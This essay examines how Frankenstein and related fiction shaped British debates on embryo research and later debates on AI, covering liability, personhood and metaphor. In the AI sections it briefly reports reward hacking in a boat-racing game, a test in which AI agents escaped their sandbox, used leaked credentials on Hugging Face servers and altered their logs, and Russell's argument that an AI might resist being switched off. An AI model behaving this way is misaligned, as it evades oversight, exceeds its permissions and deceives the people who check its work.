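Most opponents believed that a human being exists from fertilisation, so research that destroys an embryo kills someone. This objection owed nothing to fiction. Two million people signed a petition, recorded in Hansard (1985), affirming that the newly fertilised embryo is "a real, living individual human being". *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) shows that most speakers in the first debates on the report, in the autumn of 1984, opposed research, and that many borrowed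 their arguments from the campaign against abortion.

Some also feared that life would lose its value. In a speech (Hansard, 1984), John Watts, a Conservative MP, took offence at the report's use of the word "spare" for embryos. He said they were spare only because someone had created more human life than they needed, and that they could then be stored for up to ten years until somebody found a use for them. Čapek's Domin talks about his robots in much the same way, but Watts did not mention the play or any other story.

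In February 1985 the Commons gave a second reading to a private member's bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. The vote was 238 to 66, a majority so large that, according to The Spectator's *Notes* (1985), it had probably destroyed the chance of a law based on Warnock's compromise. But the bill ran out of parliamentary time, and the argument went on for another five years.

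### Two complaints about fiction

In *Life Before Birth* (1989), Edwards traced the widespread opposition to his work back to the 1930s and Aldous Huxley, whose *Brave New World*, he said, still gripped "prophets of doom". He complained that whatever embryologists did, Frankenstein, Faust or Jekyll would be "looming over every biological debate". On this view, his opponents feared tailor-made babies and cyborgs, which no embryologist was making, and had not looked at the real work. But a page or so later he conceded that most people connect embryo research with the diagnosis or treatment of disease and will admit, if pressed, that it does good, which suggests that the horror stories had not misled them very badly.

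Jon Turney, who taught science communication at University College London, made a broader case in his book *Frankenstein's Footsteps* (1998). *Curse of Frankenstein* (Turney, 1998), an article summarising the book, traces a series of episodes in which biologists gained some new power over living bodies, from Victorian vivisection to IVF and cloning. Each time, he says, people invoked Frankenstein to dramatise the choice before them. He grants that the best versions of the myth leave audiences torn between the maker and the creature. He also grants that the myth expresses real concerns, but thinks it "no help in deciding how to deal with them", because it offers only science without restraint or no science at all. He says people need a way to choose which research to promote and which to curb. Tenner found this convincing in a review of the book, also titled *Frankenstein's Footsteps*.

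Edwards's claim is easier to test than Turney's because it is about what caused the opposition. If fiction caused it, opponents should have mentioned Frankenstein and *Brave New World* often, and most often when the debate was most intense.

### Mulkay's count

In *Frankenstein and the Debate over Embryo Research*, the sociologist Michael Mulkay (1996) looked for references to science fiction in press coverage of the debate. He first examined 85 articles, editorials and features published in British newspapers and popular journals between December 1989 and May 1990, while the government's bill was going through Parliament. More than thirty strongly opposed embryo research, but only one openly used science fiction. This was the *Independent on Sunday*'s reprint of four paragraphs from *Brave New World*, which ran without comment under the title "Brave New Embryos" after the Commons had voted.

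Mulkay also read the five major parliamentary debates on embryo research between 1984 and 1988, in case fiction had mattered more at the beginning. Opponents dominated most of these debates and denounced the research fiercely, but he found that they openly used science fiction only four times, twice with *Brave New World* and twice with some version of Frankenstein. Baroness Masham recalled a film about "a man who was made in a laboratory", who escaped and did terrible things, and wondered whether embryo research might lead to a Hitler-like scheme for breeding perfect people. Dale Campbell-Savours, a Labour MP, imagined parents ordering a child who was tall, dark, handsome, or "perhaps even a Frankenstein monster if that is what one wants". Mulkay says that in both speeches the story added dread to an argument that did not depend on it.

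Supporters of research used science fiction six times in the same five debates, and they also used it in the press. *New Scientist* opened its campaign for the bill in December 1989 by denying that any embryo researcher had tried to make "a monster with bolts in its neck". In April 1990, an embryologist who chaired Progress, which campaigned for the research, told the *Mirror*, "We are not mad scientists."

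Some earlier coverage supports Edwards. In November 1987 the government published a White Paper setting out its plans for a law. *The Sun* reported it beside a still from a Frankenstein film, and another tabloid, *Today*, ran the headline "Clamp on Frankenstein Scientists". Its story began by saying that the law would ban scientists from "creating superbeings in the laboratory". Both papers mentioned that such experiments were unlikely, but gave this far less prominence than Frankenstein. *Nature* reprinted the headline with a contemptuous comment. Mulkay sampled only the last six months of the debate, so he missed this coverage, which appeared in two papers with millions of readers.

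The tabloids' hostile coverage did not last. By 1990 they were printing pictures of happy mothers with healthy IVF babies, supplied by the increasingly well-organised lobby for embryo research. Mulkay concludes that the popular papers were not consistently hostile to the research and used whatever made a good story. Even in 1987 they invoked Frankenstein to applaud the controls proposed in the government's White Paper, which left open whether to ban the research completely.

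### What the count misses

Mulkay's list of speakers who used science fiction in the early debates omits two Conservative opponents of the research. According to Hansard, in the Commons debate of November 1984 William Benyon responded to the committee's phrase "storage authority" by exclaiming, "This is indeed the brave new world." Peter Bruinvels warned of clones like those in *The Boys from Brazil*, a film about copies of Hitler. Mulkay may have passed over Benyon's phrase as a cliché, but he counted a similar one from the Earl of Lauderdale. With these two added, each side used science fiction six times, so the supporters no longer lead. The finding against Edwards still holds, because six mentions are very few in five long debates that opponents dominated.

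The press sample has weaknesses too. Mulkay counts a feature in a mass-circulation tabloid and a short item in a provincial paper as one article each, though their readerships were very different. The cuttings came from a commercial agency through Alan Handyside, an embryo researcher at Hammersmith Hospital in London who had a stake in the outcome. But the agency had scanned all the national papers, and nothing suggests that Handyside selected the cuttings to suit his side.

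A more basic difficulty with counting words is that people can be influenced by a film and never mention it. Frank Dobson, a Labour MP who supported the research, told the Commons that Frankenstein's monster "impinges heavily on our subconscious" whenever people think about embryology. A word count could not confirm or refute that. But if the monster affects everyone's subconscious, as Dobson's "our" implies, it cannot explain why some people opposed the research and others supported it. The belief that life begins at fertilisation explains the difference much better, and opponents stated it in speech after speech.

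Mulkay's numbers are weaker evidence against Turney's thesis, because Turney says the myth sometimes appears only indirectly, as when people called the structure of DNA "the secret of life". Including such indirect references makes his thesis richer but harder to test, since a critic could find traces of Frankenstein in almost any worry about biology.

### Dread and ridicule

Mulkay also found that the two sides used the image for different purposes. Critics used it to express dread of what scientists might do next, while supporters used it to portray the critics as people who confused laboratory research with horror films. Michael Meacher, the Labour MP for Oldham West, where Louise Brown was born, called the subject "fraught with fantasies of futuristic horror". He said that lurid associations with *Brave New World*, Nazi medicine and "Frankenstein experimentation" made debate very difficult.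 Edwards's complaint similarly cast his opponents as people frightened by a novel, which would have spared him from answering their claim that he was destroying human beings.

Dobson does not fit neatly on either side of this division. Mulkay counts him among the supporters who blamed fiction for other people's fears, and he did think that revulsion should not decide the matter. But he also said that we should "rightly be on our guard", and that these decisions should not be left to a "self-selected, scientific, predominantly male, elite". He took Frankenstein as a reason to supervise scientists while letting them work, which is a more sensible use of the story than dread or ridicule.

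Scientists had used Frankenstein in self-defence long before IVF. Willis (2019), in *Scientific self-fashioning after Frankenstein*, criticises Mulkay and others for assuming that the metaphor came from outside science, and collects examples from Victorian doctors and physicists. The earliest is from 1828, ten years after the novel. In a lecture on how the foetus forms, James Blundell, a London obstetrician known for his work on blood transfusion, wondered whether doctors might one day imitate the process "even in the humblest manner". He stopped there, in case his students thought he meant to bring Frankenstein from the stage "to act his part in the scenes of real life". Blundell was joking, but he was also protecting his reputation, much as Steptoe's admirers protected Steptoe's 150 years later.

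### Two imagined futures

Opponents rarely mentioned Frankenstein, but supporters were sure that he was behind their arguments. Mulkay's explanation is that the arguments resembled a science fiction plot. He quotes at length a 1988 speech by Trevor Skeet, a Conservative MP, who asked why the limit should stay at 14 days and not move to 20, 30 or 40. Skeet said that scientists might eventually grow a child entirely outside the womb, clone people, or breed them for chosen characteristics, "not in a lifetime but in two lifetimes". He expected some of them to evade any law because they thirsted for knowledge "regardless of restraint". Skeet never mentioned a novel, but his speech has powerful scientists, a forbidden subject and a distant catastrophe. A listener who knew the films could easily conclude that he had taken his ideas from them.

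That conclusion was unfair to Skeet. He started from real examples, including an animal that researchers had made by combining a sheep and a goat, and he admitted that the rest was hypothetical. He also had to speculate. As Mulkay points out, nobody can judge an unfinished technology from established facts alone, because the most important facts about it lie in the future. Anyone who wants to permit or forbid it has to imagine what will happen next. Even Warnock's committee, which tried to limit itself to "what we could realistically foresee", had to use some imagination.

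Supporters also told stories about the future. In the same speech in which he complained about futuristic fantasies, Meacher suggested that embryo research might explain birth defects and cancer and help to remedy genetic disease. He said that cells from embryos might one day repair a damaged pancreas, heart, brain or liver. "It may be a distant future, but it is foreseeable," he told the House. Opponents often disputed such claims, but Mulkay found no case in which they called them science fiction. He supposes this was because stories about scientists making monsters were well known, while there was no famous genre about embryologists curing people. He thinks it likely, though he cannot prove it, that horror stories about science weakened the campaign against the research, because supporters could dismiss gloomy predictions as fiction and present hopeful ones as science.

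Meacher's and Skeet's speculations have both turned out partly right, though nobody in 1988 could have picked out the correct parts by asking which sounded less like a film. In recent trials, doctors have given people with diabetes insulin-making cells grown from stem cells, much as Meacher hoped. Nobody has grown a child outside the womb or is known to have cloned one. But in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed extending the 14-day limit to 28 days, which is within the range Skeet had named. Supporters could say that the limit had by then lasted more than thirty years, and opponents could say that the pressure to extend it had come as Skeet warned.

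### The Act of 1990

The government took no side on embryo research. It drafted its bill with two alternative clauses, one permitting the research and one banning it, and gave members of both Houses a free vote. The Lords chose to permit it. On 23 April 1990 the Commons rejected a ban by 364 votes to 193, as Hansard records. Clarke told MPs that for anyone who believed the embryo was human from fertilisation, "that must be the end of the matter", however useful the research might be. He did not believe this himself, and was influenced by the embryo's tiny size, the chance that it might become two people, and the large share of embryos that perish naturally.

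MPs had backed Powell's ban by more than three to one in 1985, so the 1990 vote was a striking reversal, but the two votes are not quite comparable. Powell's bill came up on a Friday, when many members are away, and only 304 voted, against 557 in 1990. Supporters of embryo research had also organised in the meantime, and days before the 1990 vote some of what they had been promising was achieved. Handyside and his colleagues at Hammersmith announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested before putting them in the womb. They had chosen female embryos for couples at risk of having a son with a serious inherited disease.

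The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set up an authority to license research on embryos up to 14 days old. Researchers had to show that their work was necessary or desirable for one of five purposes: treating infertility, understanding congenital disease, understanding miscarriage, improving contraception, or detecting genetic and chromosomal faults before an embryo is implanted. Doing this research without a licence became a crime. The Act poses a problem for Turney's claim that Frankenstein limited the debate to a choice between unlimited science and none, because after six years of argument Parliament had decided which research to promote and which to curb. He could reply that Parliament did so in spite of the myth.

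### The cardinal and the hybrids

In 2008 a new bill raised the question again. Scientists who wanted to study disease in embryonic stem cells were short of human eggs, so some proposed using eggs from cows or other animals. They would replace the egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, with the nucleus of a human cell. The resulting embryo would be more than 99 per cent human, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Cardinal agrees to meet embryo scientists to discuss research*. The law would require scientists to destroy it within 14 days and make it a crime to put it into a womb. The bill also allowed "true" hybrids, made from the egg of one species and the sperm of another, which would be about half animal.

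Cardinal Keith O'Brien, the leader of Scotland's Catholics, attacked the bill in his Easter sermon in Edinburgh on 23 March. He said that Britain was about to endorse "experiments of Frankenstein proportion" without many people knowing. Two days earlier, he had told the BBC in a radio interview, "This is Frankenstein science and it must be stopped" (Christian Today, *Scottish Catholic attacks 'monstrous' embryo research*). Few of the opponents in Mulkay's study had used the image so prominently.

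Independent Catholic News' *Cardinal O'Brien to attack Embryology Bill in Easter homily* (2008) printed the sermon in full, and only one phrase of it refers to Frankenstein. The rest is mostly about the dignity of human life, the bans in other countries, and the government's refusal to let Labour MPs vote as they wished. O'Brien also argued that scientists could get the cells they needed from other sources, and he called for a permanent national commission on bioethics. Turney had complained that the myth distracts people from finding ways to choose between kinds of research, but O'Brien used the myth in the same sermon in which he proposed an institution to make such choices.

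His critics responded more to the phrase than to the proposal. Ruth Deech, a former head of the licensing authority, called his comments "ill-informed and histrionic" and said that nobody was talking about creating something half man and half animal. Her claim was accurate for the embryos scientists most wanted to make, but less so for true hybrids. Times Higher Education's *Leader* (2008) said that the cardinal's real objection rested on the sanctity of life, and that no scientific explanation would change his mind. It warned that "the more extreme the position, the easier it is to dismiss". Mulkay had noticed the same danger, although in the 1980s most of the references to Frankenstein came from supporters of the research.

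The same leader credited O'Brien with a political success, because the government gave Labour MPs a free vote on the most disputed parts of the bill. His language probably helped by getting attention, but other bishops and several Catholic ministers were also pressing for a free vote. On 19 May the Commons rejected a ban on hybrid embryos by 336 votes to 176, according to JURIST's *UK MPs reject proposed ban on hybrid embryo research* (2008). Three Catholic members of the cabinet voted for the ban. MPs also approved true hybrids, by a narrower 286 to 223, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 became law that November.

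Supporters had again been better organised. Understanding Animal Research's *Hype, hope and hybrids* recounts that the government at first leaned towards stopping the research, and changed its mind after scientists explained their work to journalists. A Cardiff University study, *UK National Newspaper Coverage of Hybrid Embryos*, found that 45 per cent of news items broadly favoured hybrids and 20 per cent opposed them. Reporters quoted scientists in favour more than anyone else. These figures do not measure how often anyone apart from the cardinal mentioned Frankenstein.

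This time opponents challenged the promise of cures as well as telling a frightening story. In an article for the *Guardian*, quoted by Catholic News Agency (2008), O'Brien complained of almost a decade of "hype-filled claims" about cures. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, had called the work a "moral endeavour" that could save thousands of lives. Some supporters of the research were uneasy about such promises, and a commentary from Progress Educational Trust admitted that the huge media interest had exaggerated the importance of the research. The cardinal was right about the exaggeration. Scientists had already learned to turn ordinary skin cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs. Within a few years, hybrid embryos had produced no cures and no monsters, and scientists had largely given up on them.

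## Frankenstein in the debate about artificial intelligence

The first recital of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted in February 2017, says that people have long fantasised about building intelligent machines. Its examples are "Mary Shelley's Frankenstein's Monster", Pygmalion's statue, the Golem of Prague (a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life in Jewish legend) and Karel Čapek's robot. It wrongly credits Čapek with coining the word "robot", which was his brother's idea. A commentator in SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017) joked that it was hard to tell whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislators.

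The document was a resolution, not a law. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose rules on who should pay when a robot causes harm.

### Electronic persons

The law at the time generally allowed victims to claim from a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided the harm. The members worried that a robot that learns from its own experience might do something nobody had foreseen, and that the victim might then have no one to sue. They listed six possible remedies for the Commission to study. Most were conventional, such as compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. The last was to give the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

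Elsewhere in the resolution, the members were more cautious. They wrote that, for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot", and that the longer a robot's training, the more responsibility its trainer should bear. They also noted that nobody can convert Asimov's laws into machine code, so those laws must apply to the people who design, make and operate robots.

Nathalie Nevejans, who taught law at the University of Artois in France, answered in March 2018 with an open letter to the Commission. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reported that more than 150 specialists in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) gave a figure of 257 signatures by June. The signatories called electronic personhood "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought Parliament had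 overrated even the most advanced robots and relied on "a robot perception distorted by science fiction" (quoted in The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*).

They also had legal objections. If the law treated a robot like a human being, the robot would acquire human rights, such as a right to dignity, as Gizmodo explained. If the law treated it like a company, people would have to represent and direct it, according to the text in UP' Magazine, and a court might as well hold those people responsible.

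The complaint about science fiction was only partly fair. The resolution's argument about unforeseeable harm did not depend on Frankenstein. But the members imagined robots far more independent than any that existed in 2017, and such robots were common in films. Even the RENFORCE post, written by a signatory, began with two film robots. In *Bicentennial Man* a warm-hearted robot lives happily among people, while in *Ex Machina* a robot that looks like a beautiful woman deceives a man to gain its freedom. The post suggested that people's views on robot rights may depend partly on which of these they have in mind.

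Opponents of electronic persons did not draw on Shelley's novel, but it would have supported their case. If the creature had been an electronic person, it would have owed compensation for the deaths of William, Clerval and Elizabeth, and Victor could have denied liability. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, calls this danger moral hazard, since developers who can shift the blame onto an AI system have less reason to design and test it carefully. This argument applies the abandonment reading of the novel to liability law.

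In October 2020, the European Parliament changed its position on giving AI systems legal personality. In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), it found this unnecessary because the harm these systems do is nearly always the result of someone "building, deploying or interfering with" them. It argued that the law can still hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk, even when nobody can trace an injury to a particular decision. Parliament adopted the text by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

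The EU's AI Act of 2024 also keeps responsibility with people and companies. It sorts AI systems by risk, places duties on those who supply or use them, and creates no electronic persons. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but the changes listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* do not include personhood.

The EU has had more trouble settling the original question of who should pay when AI causes harm. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Austria* attributes the failure mainly to differences between national laws, while Baeyaert also mentions resistance from industry. Nobody has proposed a replacement. A revised law on defective products now covers software, but a victim must usually still show that the product was defective, which is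 difficult when even its makers cannot explain its behaviour.

### The Pope on machines and persons

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, which the Vatican published on 25 May 2026. LaPresse (2026) quotes his warning that human dignity risks "being overshadowed by new forms of dehumanisation". He does not think that building AI trespasses on God's territory. According to Vatican News' *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, he denies that technology is "inherently evil" but says it is never neutral, because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it.

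Leo XIV returned to the subject on 30 October, when he spoke to AI researchers and other experts at the Vatican. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he told them that machines are instruments, not persons. AI systems, he said, have no body and do not experience joy or pain. Giving them rights or legal personality might obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing a faceless entity. He also said that people whose names go onto a list of suspects or into a border-control database risk becoming mere data to those who use it. He wants humans to keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. The Associated Press used its headline, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), to highlight his call for institutions that can put ethical principles into practice.

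Leo's worry about dehumanisation is a new form of the fear that life will lose its value. Čapek and Kass feared that people would think less of living beings once they could manufacture them. Leo denies that anyone has manufactured a living being, but fears that officials who see people only as database entries will treat them accordingly, which can happen with quite simple software. In the Netherlands in the 2010s, tax officials who relied partly on a risk-scoring program wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. There is much better evidence for this kind of devaluing than for the kind Kass predicted.

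Of Leo's two reasons for refusing legal personality to machines, the weaker is that they feel neither joy nor pain. Companies don't either, yet courts treat them as persons. Baeyaert traces the practice back to Roman law and gives New Zealand's Whanganui River as a modern example. Lawmakers gave companies and the river legal standing because it was useful, whether or not they had an inner life. The argument from responsibility is stronger. A court can question and punish a company's directors, but an AI system with legal personality might shield everyone who built it from the victim's claims.

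He is also very sure that AI systems have no experiences. Many researchers would agree about present systems, but nobody has a reliable test for experience. In Čapek's play, Domin is equally sure about his robots, but the ending gives the audience good reason to doubt him.

The day before Leo's speech, the newsletter The Culturist (2026) brought Shelley into the same discussion with *What Is Special About Human Beings?*. It takes the novel's fundamental question to be what makes human life valuable, and whether anyone can manufacture that value. Shelley's story suggests an awkward answer, since Victor manufactures the creature and a reader may well feel that its life matters as much as his.

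### Careless makers and absent fathers

Guillermo del Toro's film of *Frankenstein* reached cinemas in October 2025 and Netflix the following month. In an interview replayed in WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, he said he worried less about artificial intelligence than about "natural stupidity". But he had wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros", because Victor creates something "without considering the consequences". On this reading, Victor is at fault before the creature wakes, and his lack of planning in the novel supports that view.

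Del Toro also gives Victor an investor, a war profiteer called Harlander, who pays for the experiments because he wants to live for ever. Del Toro invented Harlander, the character who makes the film look most like Silicon Valley, and nobody in the novel pays Victor to make anything. Public Books' *Victor Frankenstein, ABD* finds a resemblance to Silicon Valley in the novel too. It describes Shelley's Victor as a gifted undergraduate about to drop out, who works with no mentor to restrain him, "like many tech disruptors today".

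The film's slogan, "Only monsters play God", presents the story as a warning against overreach. Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025) argues that the slogan is a poor guide to the film, and that the interesting part begins after the creature's eyes open, when the question becomes "what you owe to what you've made".

Opinion writers have tended to agree. The Star's *Fight AI’s Frankenstein fate* (2025) gives Shelley's lesson as "don't walk away from what you create", and adds that the decisive choice comes after creation, not before. In *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster*, Patricca (2026) writes that Victor's great failure was to walk away, and that "We are Victor now." Luzzi (2026), in the TIME essay *AI’s Frankenstein Moment*, makes the more general claim that the novel can help people understand and deal with AI.

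The advice "don't walk away" does not fit the big AI companies well, because most of them have not walked away. They run their chatbots on their own or rented computers, monitor how people use them, sell subscriptions and release a new version every few months. The objections that Hamilton and van den Belt raised against Latour apply here too, since a devoted company can still release something dangerous, and the advice does not help anyone decide whether to build the next model. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is probably the nearest thing to desertion, because anyone can then copy and alter the model, and its maker cannot recall it. But people who publish weights usually say that they are sharing the technology, and that leaving it in a few companies' hands would be more dangerous.

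Speaking on WBUR, Eileen Hunt discussed the scene in which Victor destroys the creature's unfinished female companion. She compared his fear that the two creatures would breed with a thought experiment associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which artificial intelligence multiplies until people lose control of it. Hunt called the destruction a "tyrannical and murderous act of cruelty", however good Victor's motives were.

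The parallel is real, but she overstates it by calling the creature a "super intelligence". The creature is strong, hardy and quick to learn, but Victor does not worry that it is cleverer than he is. He fears any children it might have because he expects them to be numerous and malicious. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), worries about a machine that could outthink everybody and do enormous damage without malice.

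### A creature in the dark

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described AI as a creature in his October 2025 essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that as a child he had been frightened by shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he switched on the light. With AI, he wrote, people switch on the light and find real creatures. He called the technology "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said that, as in the best fairy tales, people had made the creature.

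Clark supported his fairy-tale image with a real example, a program that OpenAI, his former employer, had trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to score more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while the boat caught fire and never finished the race. The designers had wanted it to win races but had rewarded it for points. Researchers use the term misalignment for the general problem of AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend.

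David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, in this case allegedly by frightening politicians into passing rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Sacks blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

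Even if Sacks was right about the motive, Clark may still have described the technology correctly. The charge also fits poorly with the California safety law that Anthropic had just supported, because the law's heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but not start-ups. Sacks could fairly answer that he was objecting to the combined burden of many states' laws, and that a small company may have trouble even finding out which of them apply to it.

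The same suspicion exists on the left. In his post *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026), the former Spanish minister Alberto Garzón calls the monster "a convenient story" that "distracts us from the doctor". He finds it odd that the leaders of AI companies keep announcing that their products might wipe out humanity while the companies' share prices rise. He takes other risks seriously, such as lost jobs, the power of a few private firms, and other countries' dependence on American ones, and he argues that talk of killer machines draws attention away from them.

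Garzón's question about incentives is a good one to ask of a chief executive, but it works less well against people who have no AI to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's systems possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's founders, gives similar warnings from a university.

### Does fiction point people the wrong way?

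Others object to the stories themselves, regardless of who profits from them. In 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, published *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*, based on work with researchers at Cambridge. It found that popular English-language stories about AI exaggerated either its promise or its dangers, and usually gave the AI a human body. The contributors worried that the hopeful stories would raise expectations the technology could not meet, and that the gloomy ones might lead people to argue about robot rebellions and neglect existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy.

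AI has changed so much since 2018 that some of those plots now seem less remote. But the point about bodies still holds, since the most capable systems of 2026 are programs in data centres, and an audience watching for a walking robot would miss them.

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026), Amber Sinha, an editor at Tech Policy Press, argues that panic about rogue minds and hype about utopia rely on the same flawed metaphors, which mislead the public and misdirect lawmakers. Sinha was writing in September, when President Trump had just urged the United Nations to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

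Sinha's examples are mostly ordinary technical terms. In 1955 John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence", a name McCarthy chose largely to set the project apart from a rival field. "Neural networks" that "learn" sound like brains, though engineers are adjusting numbers to reduce errors. People say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it invents a court case, as if it normally perceived the truth and had a lapse. According to Sinha, it has no idea of truth and produces correct and false sentences by the same operation. That claim is too strong, because several research groups have found patterns inside such models that track whether a statement is true. But the warning about the word is sensible, since a lawyer who expects occasional lapses will check a chatbot's citations less carefully than one who knows that it is always predicting plausible text.

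The argument is less convincing when applied to the incident that had caused much of that month's alarm. Sinha objects to reports of a "sandbox breakout" and "rogue agency", and describes the events more plainly. During a test, AI agents got past the barriers meant to contain them, used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with the logs of their actions. "Rogue" does suggest a villain with a personality, and may lead people to forget the engineers who set up the test. But the events are alarming even in Sinha's plain description, and a regulator who read only that would still want to know how to prevent such an incident.

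People who warn of losing control of AI similarly reply that their argument does not depend on the machine being a monster. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive and it is not conscious and hates no one. Shelley's creature kills because people have made it miserable, and Čapek's robots revolt because they despise their masters, so neither story contains Russell's argument.

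Critics can dispute his argument at particular points. A real system may not pursue a single goal so relentlessly, may not understand that it has an off switch, or may be unable to prevent its use. Engineers can test each of these possibilities. Pointing out that the conclusion resembles a film does not address any of them.

### Where the comparison holds

AI developers most resemble Victor in their limited understanding of what they make. Victor knows how he made the creature but understands almost nothing about it. Developers write the procedure that trains a model, but that procedure sets billions of numbers that nobody chooses one by one, and Baeyaert notes that the resulting logic may be inaccessible even to the designers. Developers are still much better placed than Victor, because they can test a model before they release it, look for patterns inside it, and train it again if they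 dislike the results. Victor first learns how his creature behaves after he has brought it to life, when it reaches for him in the night.

The creature's education also resembles machine learning more closely than it did a few years ago. In Alphr's *Frankenstein, AI and humanity’s love of fearing technology*, the anthropologist Beth Singler rejected the comparison because the creature learns slowly and through its body, by watching and listening. Her example was AlphaGo, which had played millions of games against itself when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had played perhaps 5,000 in his life. Today's chatbots, however, learn largely from what people have written, as the creature does from *Paradise Lost*, although they take in far more text than anyone could read. Singler's point about the body still holds, because the creature has endured cold and hunger before it reads about Adam,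 and a chatbot has no such experience.

She also pointed out that very few AI researchers say they are trying to create life. This matters most for the abandonment reading, which is about what Victor owes to a being that suffers. If Leo is right and AI systems feel nothing, their makers have duties only to other people, and the creature's reproaches on the glacier have no equivalent in AI. If he is wrong, those reproaches are the most relevant part of the book.

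AI development differs most from Victor's work in how and why people do it. Victor works alone and in secret, and never thinks of selling anything. AI companies employ thousands of people, answer to investors, and race one another to release products that customers already pay for. They can also copy a finished model in a few minutes, while Victor needs months to make a second creature and can stop halfway. When he destroys the unfinished companion, nobody else knows how to make another. A company could not end the danger by destroying its own model, because its competitors know roughly how to build the same thing. *R.U.R.* is a closer match here, since the shareholders in Čapek's play keep making robots after the universities ask them to make fewer.

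## Whether such stories are metaphors or forecasts

AI companies may resemble the shareholders in *R.U.R.*, but that does not show that their products will revolt as Čapek's robots did. Several novelists and critics hold that science fiction is about its author's own time, so it should not be read as a prediction. If they are right, a new technology's likeness to *Frankenstein* is no reason to fear it. People who rely on this view often forget that the likeness is no reason to feel safe either.

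### The case for metaphor

The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin gave this view its best-known statement in a 1976 introduction to her novel *The Left Hand of Darkness*: "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." The people in the novel are androgynous, and she was observing that humans already are at certain odd moments, not predicting that they would become so. She contrasts this with the common idea that science fiction writers take a present trend and exaggerate it into the future. She compares that method to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to find out what small doses will do to people, and says that the outcome in both cases is almost always cancer.

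Le Guin prefers to call such books thought experiments, and her first example is Shelley's: suppose a young doctor makes a human being in his laboratory, and see what happens. She leaves prediction to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists, and complains that a worried society keeps mistaking artists for them. Her essay is playful and tells readers to distrust everything she says, and she grants that extrapolation is "an element" in the genre. But her account suits *Frankenstein* well, since the novel's preface disclaims serious belief in the event behind the story.

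The Marxist critic Fredric Jameson (1982), in *Progress Versus Utopia*, went further and rejected the usual defence of science fiction, that it prepares readers for rapid change, partly because its futures date so quickly. The gleaming automated cities of older stories had turned out to be "merely the future of one moment of what is now our own past". He thought that a story set centuries ahead instead makes the reader's own time look like history, so that a shopping centre or a missile base becomes visible as if for the first time. Because writers can build their futures only out of what they know, he thought the genre's deepest purpose was to show, through its failures, how little anyone can imagine a really different world.

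Jameson uses George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as one example. Orwell's Party has complete technological control over everyone, but it has also stamped out free thought, and Orwell wants to show that science decays without free thought. Jameson says that both cannot be true. Orwell had seen the difficulty, since his Party tolerates honest research into weapons and surveillance. A novelist can make such an arrangement believable without working out whether it could last, as a forecaster would have to.

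In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) applied the idea to AI. The entrepreneur Elon Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and improves itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields, destroying civilisation as a side effect. Chiang compared this AI to a technology start-up, which grows as fast as it can, crushes its competitors and ignores the damage. Silicon Valley, he wrote, had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thought the people giving these warnings were probably sincere, but that their fears revealed more about them than about any machine.

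In a 2021 interview, which Jason Kottke excerpted in his blog post *Ted Chiang*, Chiang said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would worry much less about a new technology if the whole world worked like Denmark, with universal health care and child care and perhaps a basic income. In his view, most of what people dread is that companies will use the technology to cut jobs.

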